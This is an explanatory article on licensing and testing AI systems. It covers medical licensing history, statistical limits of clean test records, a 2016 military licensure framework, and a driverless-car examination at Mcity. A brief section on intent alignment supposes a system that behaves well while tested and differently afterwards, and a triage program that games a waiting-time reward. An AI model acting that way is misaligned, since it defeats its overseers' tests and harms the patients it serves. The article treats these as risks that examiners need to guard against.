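# Certifying and testing the competence of AI systems before deployment

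## What a licence certifies, and why trained systems are hard to certify

Certifying or licensing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking, before it is deployed, whether it can do a stated task well enough under stated conditions, and limiting what it may do afterwards. The approach is modelled on the way societies admit people to risky or skilled work. A would-be doctor, pilot or driver studies, takes exams, practises under supervision, and then gets permission to do some things and not others. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, regulators and companies have proposed or tried similar arrangements for driverless cars, medical software, aircraft parts, weapons, and general-purpose language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields.

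The analogy is hard to apply to trained systems because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers pick a general mathematical structure, feed it examples or let it practise, and adjust the numbers inside it (often billions of them) until its outputs are good enough. They can learn little from reading those numbers about what the system will do in a case they have not tried. Much of the argument for trusting the system therefore has to rest on tests, and it is hard to judge how much a test result proves.

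Competence is the ability to do a stated task well enough under stated conditions. A certification is a formal statement by an examining body that a system, or its maker, meets a stated standard. A licence is permission from an authority to perform certain tasks within stated limits, and the authority can take it back.

### The parts of a professional licence

A human licence certifies only that its holder meets the minimum standard for entering a profession, and its purpose is to protect the public (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025, *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*). Patients cannot easily tell a capable surgeon from an incapable one, and a surgeon's mistakes may be permanent, so a third party checks beforehand. A licensing examination therefore has to separate candidates who meet the standard from those who do not. Its designers do not intend the scores to rank the people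 who pass or to predict who will do well in the job.

For a doctor, the check has roughly six parts. An accredited school provides the training. Examinations test knowledge and some skills. During supervised practice, the trainee does real work while a qualified person checks each decision or a sample of them. The licence has a scope of practice, which defines the tasks and people it covers and how independently the holder may work. The holder must renew it, often through continuing education and sometimes by taking another test. A board can discipline the holder or revoke the licence.

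Each part covers something the others miss. An examination lasts a few days at most and can test only a small part of medicine, so years in an accredited school give the board some reason to believe that the candidate also learned what the exam left out. Supervision shows how the candidate copes with real patients and long shifts. Discipline catches people who passed every earlier stage but later practised badly. The order can vary slightly. In pandemics or severe shortages, as Margolis and colleagues note, authorities sometimes grant provisional licences so that more practitioners can start work, and these licences can require holders to pass the examination later to keep their jobs.

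American states license physicians to practise medicine in general, and specialty boards then certify some of them in fields such as plastic surgery. The law relies heavily on doctors to notice when a case is beyond them and refer the patient elsewhere, but a trained system may not reliably recognise its own limits.

Licensing can also restrict competition. Medieval guilds used entry rules largely to control trade and prices, and critics say modern licensing boards do something similar. Margolis and colleagues cite estimates that more than 1,100 occupations in the United States require a licence, covering around 30% of workers. In one Utah case, a licensing board ordered a woman to stop braiding hair without a cosmetology licence, and the court found that her service fell outside the board's role of protecting the public. Any AI licensing scheme that established developers help to write would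 deserve the same suspicion.

### Where medical licensing came from

In 1896 the physician Thomas McDavitt told colleagues in Minnesota that less than twenty years earlier practically anyone could practise medicine anywhere in the United States, and that the average medical college had turned out to be a diploma mill (summarised in Potter, *Medical Education and State License Examinations*). States had at first accepted a diploma as proof of fitness to practise. That worked only if schools taught honestly and examined their students strictly, and *The Appointment of State Boards of Medical and Dental Examiners* (Carr, 1901) reported that experience had shown both assumptions to be false. State boards of examiners took over the job of judging who was fit to practise. The US Supreme Court upheld their authority in 1889, in a case brought by Dent, a West Virginia practitioner.

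The boards' examinations were themselves flawed. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published the Flexner Report, a survey of the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. He found that in 1906 the worst school in Chicago, which had no entrance requirement, laboratory teaching or hospital, had the best record of any Chicago school in the state board examinations. Candidates took written tests whose questions repeated from year to year, and publishers sold books of model answers. Flexner wanted candidates to face a real patient, gather the facts and propose what to do. "The power to examine is the power to destroy," he told the boards in 1911, meaning that a proper practical test would put bad schools out of business. According to the minutes published as *National Confederation of State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards* (1911), the boards adopted his recommendations on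 preliminary education, on refusing to recognise poorly equipped schools, and on practical examinations.

Enforcing a test changes the supply of candidates, with both good and bad effects. Nearly half the medical schools that Flexner had investigated failed the new standards and closed, according to the University of Houston's *The Flexner Report*. The average quality of doctors rose, but only two of the seven Black medical schools survived. The American Medical Association, which pressed for the reforms, also hoped to limit who could become a doctor.

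### Competence and intention

In the Dent case, the Supreme Court reasoned that a state may protect its people against the consequences of "ignorance and incapacity as well as of deception and ...", as *States May Regulate Medical Practice* quotes the ruling. Incapacity and deception are different faults, since a doctor can mean well but know too little, or be skilled and still cheat patients.

AI safety researchers draw a similar distinction. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano used the term "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". Whether it succeeds is a matter of competence. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) argued that competence may well improve with time, but that alignment is a separate challenge that will probably remain as systems grow more sophisticated.

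A hypothetical hospital program reads doctors' referral letters and sorts them by urgency. One version has the right goal but lacks skill: it misreads abbreviations and files a patient with chest pain under "routine". Another version reads every letter perfectly, but its training rewarded short average waiting times, so it has learned to push slow, complicated cases to the back of the queue. The patient with chest pain waits under both versions. More practice at reading letters would help the first version, but it wouldn't fix the second and might make it better at picking out the slow cases.

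It is hard to say what software is "trying" to do. Developers cannot simply infer a system's goal from the score they used to train it, just as evolution selected human beings for leaving offspring but few people organise their lives around that. A system with good intentions can also cause harm if it is incompetent. Still, the distinction between trying and competence matters to an examiner, because a competence test shows that a system can do a task but gives weaker evidence that it will do the task when nobody is testing. A capable system with some other aim might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

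Can anyone tell the two kinds of failure apart from outside? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a partial method. They put the same question to the same model many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model picks the same wrong answer on every run. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the ratio of variance to total error. It runs from 0, when all mistakes are consistent, to 1, when none are.

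A made-up example shows why this matters to an examiner. Two systems each average 80% on an exam of 100 yes-or-no questions. System A gets the same 20 questions wrong at every sitting, while System B has a one-in-five chance of getting any question wrong. Measured by squared error, A's incoherence is 0 and B's is 0.8. Running B five times and taking the majority answer would raise its score to about 94%, provided that its errors on different runs are independent. A would stay at 80%. But if A's 20 questions have something in common, an examiner can bar A from handling that kind of case, which wouldn't work for B because it can fail on any question. A single sitting would not reveal these differences, since both systems would score about 80%.

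In tests on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, using models from 2025 such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when they compared long and short runs on the same question. In one family of models, the larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. However, bias in this sense covers false beliefs as well as wrong goals, so a low share of error from variance does not show that a system is pursuing a goal. Rare but deliberate misbehaviour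 also might not turn up in 30 runs. For licensing, the practical lesson is that examiners should ask each question many times, and should include long tasks if the system will do them once deployed.

### How a trained system differs from a human candidate

A medical licensing exam works partly because examiners can assume that certain abilities come together in people. Someone who can interpret a difficult heart tracing can almost certainly also read a clock, recognise a joke, and remember what the patient said two minutes ago, so nobody tests those things. The validity of an exam for humans, meaning the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, depends on many such unspoken assumptions.

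A trained model may answer specialist questions better than most specialists and then fail at a task no examiner thought to test. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) favours licensing AI tools somewhat as states license clinicians, but says that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models that excel at test questions may still invent facts, flatter the user, or fail unpredictably in real settings. A model also has not been through the equivalent of an accredited medical school. Its training may have covered far more text than any student could read, but no accrediting body can vouch for what it learned from that text.

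Then there is the environment. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. Suppose that the letter-sorting program grades typed letters correctly 99% of the time and handwritten ones 80% of the time. The hospital tests it on a batch in which 95% of the letters are typed, and it scores

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 98%.

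The hospital then lends the program to a rural clinic where 90% of the letters are handwritten. Its accuracy there is

0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 80% ≈ 82%.

The program is the same, but the mix of letters has changed, and its mistakes have risen from about one letter in fifty to nearly one in five. This is a mild case of the problem, because an examiner who had reported results for the two kinds of letter separately could have predicted the rise. If the next clinic sends letters in Portuguese, and nobody has tried the program on Portuguese, the test results can't be used to predict its error rate. Distribution shift also affects people. A driver from Arizona may do badly in snow, but most drivers notice the snow and slow down.

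A surgeon's skill drifts over years, and boards set renewal dates accordingly, but a developer can replace an AI system overnight. The new version may be better on average and worse at something specific, because the same internal numbers serve many skills and retraining to improve one can impair another. A licence attached to the product's name would cover the new version even though nobody had examined it. Trained systems must therefore be recertified after changes as well as at regular intervals, and somebody must decide which changes are big enough to require it.

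The last big difference is scale. If one doctor misunderstands a drug interaction, the error affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague or pharmacist who learned from different teachers may catch it. If ten thousand clinics use a model that makes the same error, all of them are exposed to it at once. Checking the answer with a second copy of the model will not help much, because the copy has the same fault.

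In some ways, trained systems are easier to examine than people. An examiner can test software ten thousand times without fatigue affecting the results, freeze the exact version that took the test, replay the case that went wrong, and change one detail to see what happens. Once a developer makes a correction, it reaches every copy.

### How testing can raise competence

Besides measuring competence, testing can make the systems in use more competent in three ways.

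One way a test can improve the programs in use is by rejecting weak ones. If a hospital tries five letter-sorting programs and turns four away, the one it keeps is probably better than the average of the five, even though no program has improved. How much better depends on how accurate the test is and how many attempts each developer gets. Suppose a weak program has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If its maker may submit ten slightly different versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Boards that license people have to think about retakes for the same reason, but a software company can produce new candidates much faster than a medical school can.

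Testing can also show developers what to repair. A mark of 82% alone is little use to them, but if a breakdown shows that most of the errors were on handwritten rather than typed letters, they know to collect more handwriting. Developers who train a program on the letters it failed will raise its score, but perhaps nothing else, which is the danger Flexner saw in the books of model answers. The examiner therefore needs fresh letters for the next attempt.

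The remaining way is restriction, which requires no improvement to the program. The hospital could license it for typed letters only and give the handwritten ones to a clerk. At the rural clinic, the program's accuracy on the letters it is allowed to read would rise from 82% to 99%. The places, weather, users and other circumstances for which a system is approved are its operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. The drawback of restriction is that the clerk at this clinic would have to read nine letters out of ten. It also requires a reliable way to tell typed letters from handwritten ones, which would need its own test.

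### What a clean record proves

If the program passes its test without a serious mistake, a statistical rule called the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate. After *n* independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

The derivation takes a few lines. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

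(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would have produced a record with no failures less than 5% of the time.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They warned that a complication that has not happened yet may still happen.

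In a test of the letter-sorting program, each urgent letter is a trial, and an urgent letter put in the routine pile is a failure. If the hospital tries 300 urgent letters and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the hospital receives 500 urgent letters a week, that result is still compatible with about five dangerous mistakes every week. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 urgent letters in a row without a failure. One failure among the original 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

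The figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, and that comparing them can mislead. A hospital program with no events in 100 trials has a limit of 3%, and one with none in 1,000 has a limit of 0.3%, but the difference may reflect only how many trials each hospital ran.

The rule's conditions are a more serious problem. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule lists them: the trials must be independent, each must have only two possible outcomes, and the probability of failure must stay constant. If the 300 letters came from four doctors with tidy habits, they count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. If the developer updates the program, the count strictly applies only to the old version, and the new one starts from zero unless somebody can show that the change did not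 affect this task. Somebody also has to notice each failure, because a misfiled letter that nobody catches is counted as a success. Above all, the letters still to come must resemble the letters in the test. However many typed letters the program files without a mistake, they put no limit on its failure rate for handwritten ones.

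## The 2016 proposal to license autonomous military systems

In early 2016 the US Air Force Research Laboratory asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, to assess a licensing scheme for autonomous systems. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) concluded that conventional testing would not generally be enough to show that such systems were safe and effective, and that licensing could help. Under their scheme, an authority would permit a particular system to carry out specified missions in specified environments under a specified plan of operation. They compared this to a driver's licence, which lets its holder drive a car but not a motorcycle or a bus. They did not try the scheme on a real system.

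### Why testing every case is impossible

Testers can check that a remotely piloted aircraft carries out its pilot's commands faithfully. An autonomous aircraft also has to choose sensible commands for itself, in situations its designers may never have listed. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and friendly forces could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. If twelve conditions can each take ten values, there are 10¹² combinations. A thousand computers, each simulating one flight per second, would need about 32 years to try them all.

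If a system keeps learning after its test, the version in use is no longer quite the version that passed. In a companion volume of technical appendices, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) imagined an autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing. It might learn to approach more slowly, brake more gently and use more of the runway. Passing an earlier test on a short runway would then be poor evidence that it could still stop in time. The rule of three would not help, because it assumes a constant failure rate. An enemy might even teach the aircraft a bad habit by rewarding that behavior while little is at stake, then exploit it in battle.

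### Claim, evidence and argument

Tate and colleagues wanted developers to build an argument that a system is dependable, instead of testing it in every case. They borrowed the idea from the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, had already suggested safety cases for software that changes while it runs, arguing that fixed standards work best in fields that change slowly enough for the rules to reflect past experience. Tate and colleagues adopted a broader form that other researchers had developed, the "dependability case", which can cover reliability, computer security or mission success as well as safety.

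Each case has three parts. The claim states a behaviour and the conditions in which it must hold, for example that a drone will not crash into obstacles. The evidence may include mathematical proofs about the software, test results, records of use in similar conditions, and the developer's track record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by breaking the claim into smaller ones. To avoid crashing, the drone must detect buildings in flight and steer around them. A thousand successful detections support the first smaller claim, but the drone could still crash if it steers badly.

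A project's history also counts as evidence. Tate and colleagues reason that engineers probably understand why their system behaves as it does if they can fix a fault without new ones appearing, and probably don't if one fix after another fails. Good behaviour in situations that nobody planned for is stronger evidence than success in a rehearsed mission.

Tate (2019) later summarised the proposal in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* and argued that examiners must measure a system's reasoning as well as its performance. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it as a tree, failed to understand that trees are impassable, planned a bad path, or chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. Each fault needs a different repair, so measuring reasoning would help developers improve the system as well as grade it. It is also Tate's main reason for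 trusting a system in untested situations, because a system that has consistently acted for the right reasons should keep behaving well when the scene changes.

This reasoning suits a system built from separate parts for seeing, recognising and planning, because engineers can record what each part passes to the next. It is weaker for a single large network that turns camera images directly into steering, because engineers may not find anything inside it that corresponds to "this is a tree". The Department of Defense warns that it can be impossible to evaluate a trained component's internal workings directly. Its example is a vehicle that stops whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the shape, and so could pass a test on stop signs for the wrong reason.

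### The normative oracle

In software testing, an oracle is a means of deciding whether a program has behaved correctly. Tate and colleagues proposed "normative oracles" for judging a system's behaviour against a standard of how it ought to behave. They liken the three parts of an oracle to an answer key, a grader and a score. The answer key specifies good and bad behaviour, the grader is a method for comparing the system's behaviour with the key, and the score is the result, given either as a pass or fail or as a matter of degree.

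A drone might have to keep its air speed within 3% of a target. If the target is 20 metres per second, the answer key is the range from 19.4 to 20.6. The grader could be a program that checks the speed against that range once a second. If the drone stays within the range for 570 seconds of a 600-second flight, it scores 95%. Somebody still has to decide whether 95% is good enough, and whether it matters if the drone was beside a building during the other 30 seconds.

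Judging an outcome can be much easier than choosing the action. For example, it is easy to tell that a vehicle has got stuck in rough terrain, even if a good path through it may be hard to find. A simple program could therefore grade thousands of simulated journeys without knowing the best route for any of them. This advantage is smaller in deployment, because an oracle that recognises a bad outcome only once it has happened can't prevent it. Some failures are also hard to detect even afterwards. If a reconnaissance drone misses a hidden truck, its record of the mission will appear to show no error.

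Tate and colleagues use a driverless car to explain why the hardest oracles to write fall between engineering details and final outcomes. An engineer can specify the right voltage for a circuit, and anyone can specify that the car must not crash. It is harder to specify when the car hesitates too long at a green light, makes too many left turns at busy times, or brakes uncomfortably for its passengers. Judging this means looking at the whole drive, and may need human experts. Tate and colleagues nevertheless expect oracles at this level to supply the most useful evidence. One likely reason is that crashes are too rare to reveal much in a test of reasonable length.

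### How the drone's licence grows

The authority would widen a system's licence as evidence accumulates. In the main example given by Tate and colleagues, a drone plans its own reconnaissance flights. Tests show that high winds push it off its path and make its estimates of its air and ground speed less accurate, which makes collisions more likely near trees, buildings and power lines. The authority might first license the drone for light winds over flat terrain. Later licences would allow either heavier winds or obstacles, but not both, and the last would allow general operation.

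A drone that passes separate tests in strong wind and among trees may still crash when it faces both, so the combination needs its own test. Suppose a drone strays up to 1 metre from its path in light wind and up to 6 metres in strong wind, and plans to pass obstacles at a distance of 4 metres. It would pass a strong-wind test over flat ground, where there is nothing to hit, and a light-wind test among trees, where it would stay at least 3 metres clear. Among trees in strong wind, it could stray far enough to hit one.

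Someone also has to measure the wind to establish whether the drone is still within its licence. Strong wind spoils the drone's own speed estimates, so its onboard measurements may be unreliable for this, and its operators may need a separate instrument.

A restricted licence is worth having only if the system is still useful under the restrictions. Tate and colleagues suggest that a drone intended for all weathers could first be licensed for daytime flights in fair weather, if commanders have enough use for those, and that the flight records could support a wider licence. Those records might reveal general faults, but flights in calm weather can't test how the drone handles a gale.

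The companion volume compares this progression to Maryland's rules for new drivers. For their first 151 days, these drivers may not carry passengers under 18 without a supervising driver, unless the passengers are close family. An accident or driving offence restarts their 18-month provisional period. California's staged permits for driverless cars follow a similar pattern. But Tate and colleagues point out that the rules for teenagers grew out of long observation of many young drivers, and nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of drone.

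### Monitoring and recertification

Engineers can build some oracles into the finished system as run-time monitors, which check its behaviour during use and trigger a correction when something goes wrong. A monitor might, for example, switch a drone to a simpler, safer controller. But a built-in oracle is part of the system and no longer an independent check on it, so testers need a new oracle to judge how well the built-in one works.

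Tate and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bug in the Boeing 787 airliner. Its transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's position, handles data in packets. The developers built the check for misaligned packets into a new routine for dealing with them. They set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. They could have found out by logging each repair and how long it took.

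For systems that keep learning, Tate and colleagues proposed recertification at set intervals, after particular events, or both. If a monitor found a growing mismatch between a system's decisions and its oracles, the authority could recall the system for testing. The new licence might be wider or narrower than the old one. If it was narrower, operators might be able to reset the system to the version they first received. Data from systems in use would also help to license those still in development. They therefore argued that in practice there may be no "end of test phase" for such systems.

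The 2016 proposal gives no estimate of what this would cost. If fifty drones each learn from their own flights, they become fifty different systems, and a test of one is only partial evidence about the others. The operator could pool the data, retrain the drones centrally and test a single new version before installing it on all of them. This would be cheaper, but the drones could no longer adapt during a mission, which may be why the military wanted them to learn.

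### Gaps in the proposal

An oracle can be no better than the requirement it is based on. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that current practice seldom produces requirements that are complete, unambiguous and testable enough for software to turn into oracles. The companion volume's worked example, a self-driving lorry, has the same problem. Its test for "stops at red lights" is that the brakes stop the vehicle within *n* metres of the light, but somebody still has to choose *n*. For "follows local traffic laws", it leaves the measure blank.

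Licensing individual parts is another difficulty. Testing a whole system repeatedly is slow and expensive, so Tate and colleagues hoped that an authority could license the parts and combine the results. This is sometimes simple. If the lorry's route planner can handle rough ground but its drivetrain needs smooth tarmac, the whole lorry must be licensed only for smooth tarmac. Engineers can also check that each part supplies what the next one needs. In the companion volume's example, the part that locates stop signs needs 99.999% detection at 40 metres, and the detector is specified to exceed that rate at 50 metres.

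A delivery drone in the same volume is a harder case. One licensed part works out the drone's position, and another plans paths along major roads while avoiding fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. Tate and colleagues warn that both parts could work as licensed and the drone might still hit a car coming along the road. Limiting the drone to the narrowest of its parts' licences would not help, because neither licence covers moving obstacles. Somebody has to anticipate the problem or discover it by testing the whole drone.

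When requirements change, engineers have to alter the system and then get it licensed again, because the earlier evidence and arguments may no longer hold. Tate and colleagues wanted a theory that would show which evidence remains valid after a design change, but they did not have one.

Simulation makes repeated testing cheaper, but the simulator needs testing too. If its gusts are too gentle, it will pass a drone that real gusts would blow into a tree. Tate and colleagues think simulation can cover conditions between those tested physically, and sometimes conditions beyond them. They also say the whole scheme depends on the hypothesis that limiting the environment and grading behaviour at a high level will cut the necessary tests to a manageable number. If the hypothesis is false for some system, there will still be too many cases to test, even within the limits of the licence.

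### What later defence guidance adopted

The Pentagon already had bodies that might issue such licences. In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019), Tate noted that the department's weapon, laser and software safety boards acted much like certifying bodies, but that their work was poorly integrated with other testing. Licensing would mean ending the divisions between development tests, operational tests and checks after deployment, which Tate expected to be a major cultural challenge. Tate presented the framework alongside the contents of a course on testing autonomous systems, and the 2025 guidebook takes several definitions from that course.

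Some of the proposal's ideas about testing in service also appear in official procedures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to withhold a set of test data from the developers and to include examples unlike those used in training. Programme managers must set criteria for retesting a system after it enters service, and testers must support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version. But as issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. The 2016 companion volume related its adaptive systems to reinforcement learning, so the manual excludes many of the systems for which Tate and colleagues most wanted a new approach.

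The nearest thing to the 2016 licence is "task-based certification", which the Department of Defense recommends in its 2025 guidebook. Testers certify a system for specific tasks in limited operations and add tasks as it improves, much as human operators gain qualifications during training. They do not certify it for any task on which it has not proved trustworthy enough. The guidebook is advice rather than a directive, and the only tool it suggests for this method is a 2014 framework for writing the requirements of information systems.

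The guidebook also discusses systems that keep learning in use. A vehicle that once got stuck on fallen branches might start to avoid brown surfaces, and testers would have to work out whether it had learned a useful lesson or would now refuse to cross ordinary brown ground. The Department of Defense recommends continuous testing, run-time monitoring and several other methods for such systems, but not task-based certification.

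## A driving test for driverless cars

Unlike Tate and colleagues, researchers at the University of Michigan have tried their licensing scheme on a real system. Their test centre, Mcity, is a mock town with traffic lights and roundabouts. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) described a two-part examination that they gave to Autoware.Universe, a free driving program that many researchers use. Autoware is a "Level 4" system, meaning that it can drive without human help, but only under set conditions, which here were city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather.

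In the first part, the Driver Licensing Test, the examiners check how the car reacts to situations they have chosen in advance. In the second, the Driving Intelligence Test, they let the car drive around a simulated town and estimate how often it would crash. Both are behavioural tests, so the examiners don't need to know how the software works.

### Why not just count miles?

The obvious alternative is to put the cars on real roads, with a human ready to take over, and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

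3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. Suppose the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this, the same hundred cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. If they were only 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

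Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matches that rate with 1.6 million crash-free miles, or that it is 20% better with 65 million miles of driving. Bigger fleets, such as Waymo's, cover the required miles sooner. But the public has to share the road with the cars while the evidence comes in.

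Miles also differ in difficulty. *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019) cites a General Motors report in which the frequency per mile of situations such as left turns and blocked lanes differed by up to a factor of 40 between San Francisco and Phoenix. A company that tests on easy streets can quickly build a clean record but learn little from it.

Some safety researchers think Kalra and Paddock framed the problem too pessimistically. One of them points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so it makes more sense to ask how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

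### The Driver Licensing Test

The licensing test has 14 scenarios. In some, the car has to follow another vehicle, make a left or right turn, enter a roundabout, or obey a traffic light. In others, it has to respond to a hazard created by someone else, such as a driver who cuts in or drifts across from the oncoming lane, or a pedestrian who steps into the road where there is no crosswalk. Liu and colleagues chose the scenarios with the help of a longer list in Peng's paper. They say the 14 represent 71.5% of crashes in the area, but they do not claim that the scenarios cover all city driving.

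Each scenario contains dozens of cases. In the cut-in scenario, a slower vehicle moves into the car's lane and holds its speed. Two numbers define a case: the gap between the vehicles when the cut-in begins, and the difference in their speeds. If the car is closing at speed *v* and the gap is *d*, the gentlest steady braking that avoids a collision is roughly

*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

ignoring reaction time. With a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 10 metres, the car must slow by 1.25 metres per second every second, which is mild. With a gap of 4 metres it must slow by about 3.1, which its passengers would certainly notice.

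Liu and colleagues used recorded traffic to decide how hard a test case could fairly be. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of traffic recordings, and looked at how hard the human drivers had braked. A case is trivial if it needs no more braking than the gentlest 20% of the recorded cut-ins. The next 70% of the scale is low risk, the next 9% is medium, and the hardest 1% is high. A case is infeasible if it needs harder braking than the recorded drivers managed. The examiners discarded the trivial and infeasible cases and spread 46 cut-in cases over the remaining range, with more where the risk was high.

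Recorded human driving can therefore provide the kind of threshold that the 2016 military proposal did not specify, at least for situations common enough to appear in the recordings.

The examiners ran every case three times because driving software can respond differently to the same situation. A collision in any run fails the case, the scenario and the whole test. Even with this strict rule, three runs can miss an intermittent fault. A car that crashes in one out of ten runs of a case still has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing it.

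### How Autoware did

Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios and failed eight, according to the detailed results in the 2025 paper. The abstract also gives six passes, but the introduction mistakenly gives eight.

In October 2026 the team published a revised version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and renamed the licensing test the "Behavioral Competency Test". In this version, Autoware again passed six scenarios, but not the same six. The scenarios also represent a smaller share of local crashes, 63.3%.

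| Scenario | Cases failed (2025) | Runs with a collision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Car follows another vehicle | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Vehicle drifts in from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 of 51 | 71% |
| Vehicle turns left as the car goes straight | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Car makes an unprotected left turn | 0 of 53 | 3% |
| Vehicle turns right as the car goes straight | 39 of 72 | 3% |
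| Car turns right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Car enters a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 7% |
| Vehicle enters a roundabout as the car goes round | 55 of 74 | 46% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 0 of 40 | 0% |

In 2025 Autoware passed 499 of the 723 cases, or 69%. It failed many of the others by a wide margin. In one low-risk case, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead. The car didn't brake until it was very near, never decelerated at more than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. In another, a vehicle turned left across its path. Autoware began braking within a second, but its deceleration peaked at 3 m/s² when it needed more than 4.3 m/s². A developer can see from these details that the pedestrian case calls for earlier and harder braking,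 while the left-turn case mainly calls for harder braking.

The two sets of results differ enough to make them an awkward basis for a licence. Autoware went from failing 14 cut-in cases to failing none, and from no failures on unprotected left turns to a few crashes. The examiners had changed the number of cases in both scenarios, but that can't be the whole explanation, because roundabout entry had 40 cases both times and Autoware went from no failures there to collisions in 7% of runs. An authority that had used the 2025 results to approve Autoware for the six scenarios it passed would have approved it for two in which it later crashed.

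The later roundabout figure also shows why repeat runs matter. It works out to 8 collisions in 120 runs. Each case was run three times, and eight is not a multiple of three, so at least one case must have ended in a crash on some runs but not on others.

Approving the car only for the scenarios it passes would be difficult, because an operator can plan routes that avoid roundabouts but can't stop other drivers from cutting in or pedestrians from stepping off the kerb. This is one reason for the seemingly harsh rule that any failure fails the whole test.

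A pass also doesn't show how well the car drove. In 2025 Autoware took an average of 1.31 seconds to react to pedestrians at a crosswalk, slower than 75% of human drivers. In the 2026 version Liu and colleagues graded caution as well as collisions. Autoware usually waited at crosswalks for several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path. It also overreacted to cut-ins about 81% of the time. A car that brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect may get hit from behind.

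### Simulated traffic

The Driving Intelligence Test takes place in a computer model of Mcity, with six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Simulated drivers fill the streets, and they follow other vehicles and change lanes much as people do. Standard models of driving never produce a crash, so Liu and colleagues added human error. At any moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice another vehicle, a light or a sign for a while.

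Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then adjusted the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes matched Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. As they explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, they scaled the chance of each error up or down by at most a factor of two, ran the simulation again, and repeated. In the finished version, simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because they had tuned the simulation to the same records. A match with crashes in a different state, which they had not used for tuning, would be more convincing.

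At that rate, a human driver has one crash about every 333,000 miles. Nearly all the driving in a simulator that faithfully reproduced real traffic would therefore be uneventful, and testing a good car there would take almost as many miles as testing it on the road.

### Importance sampling

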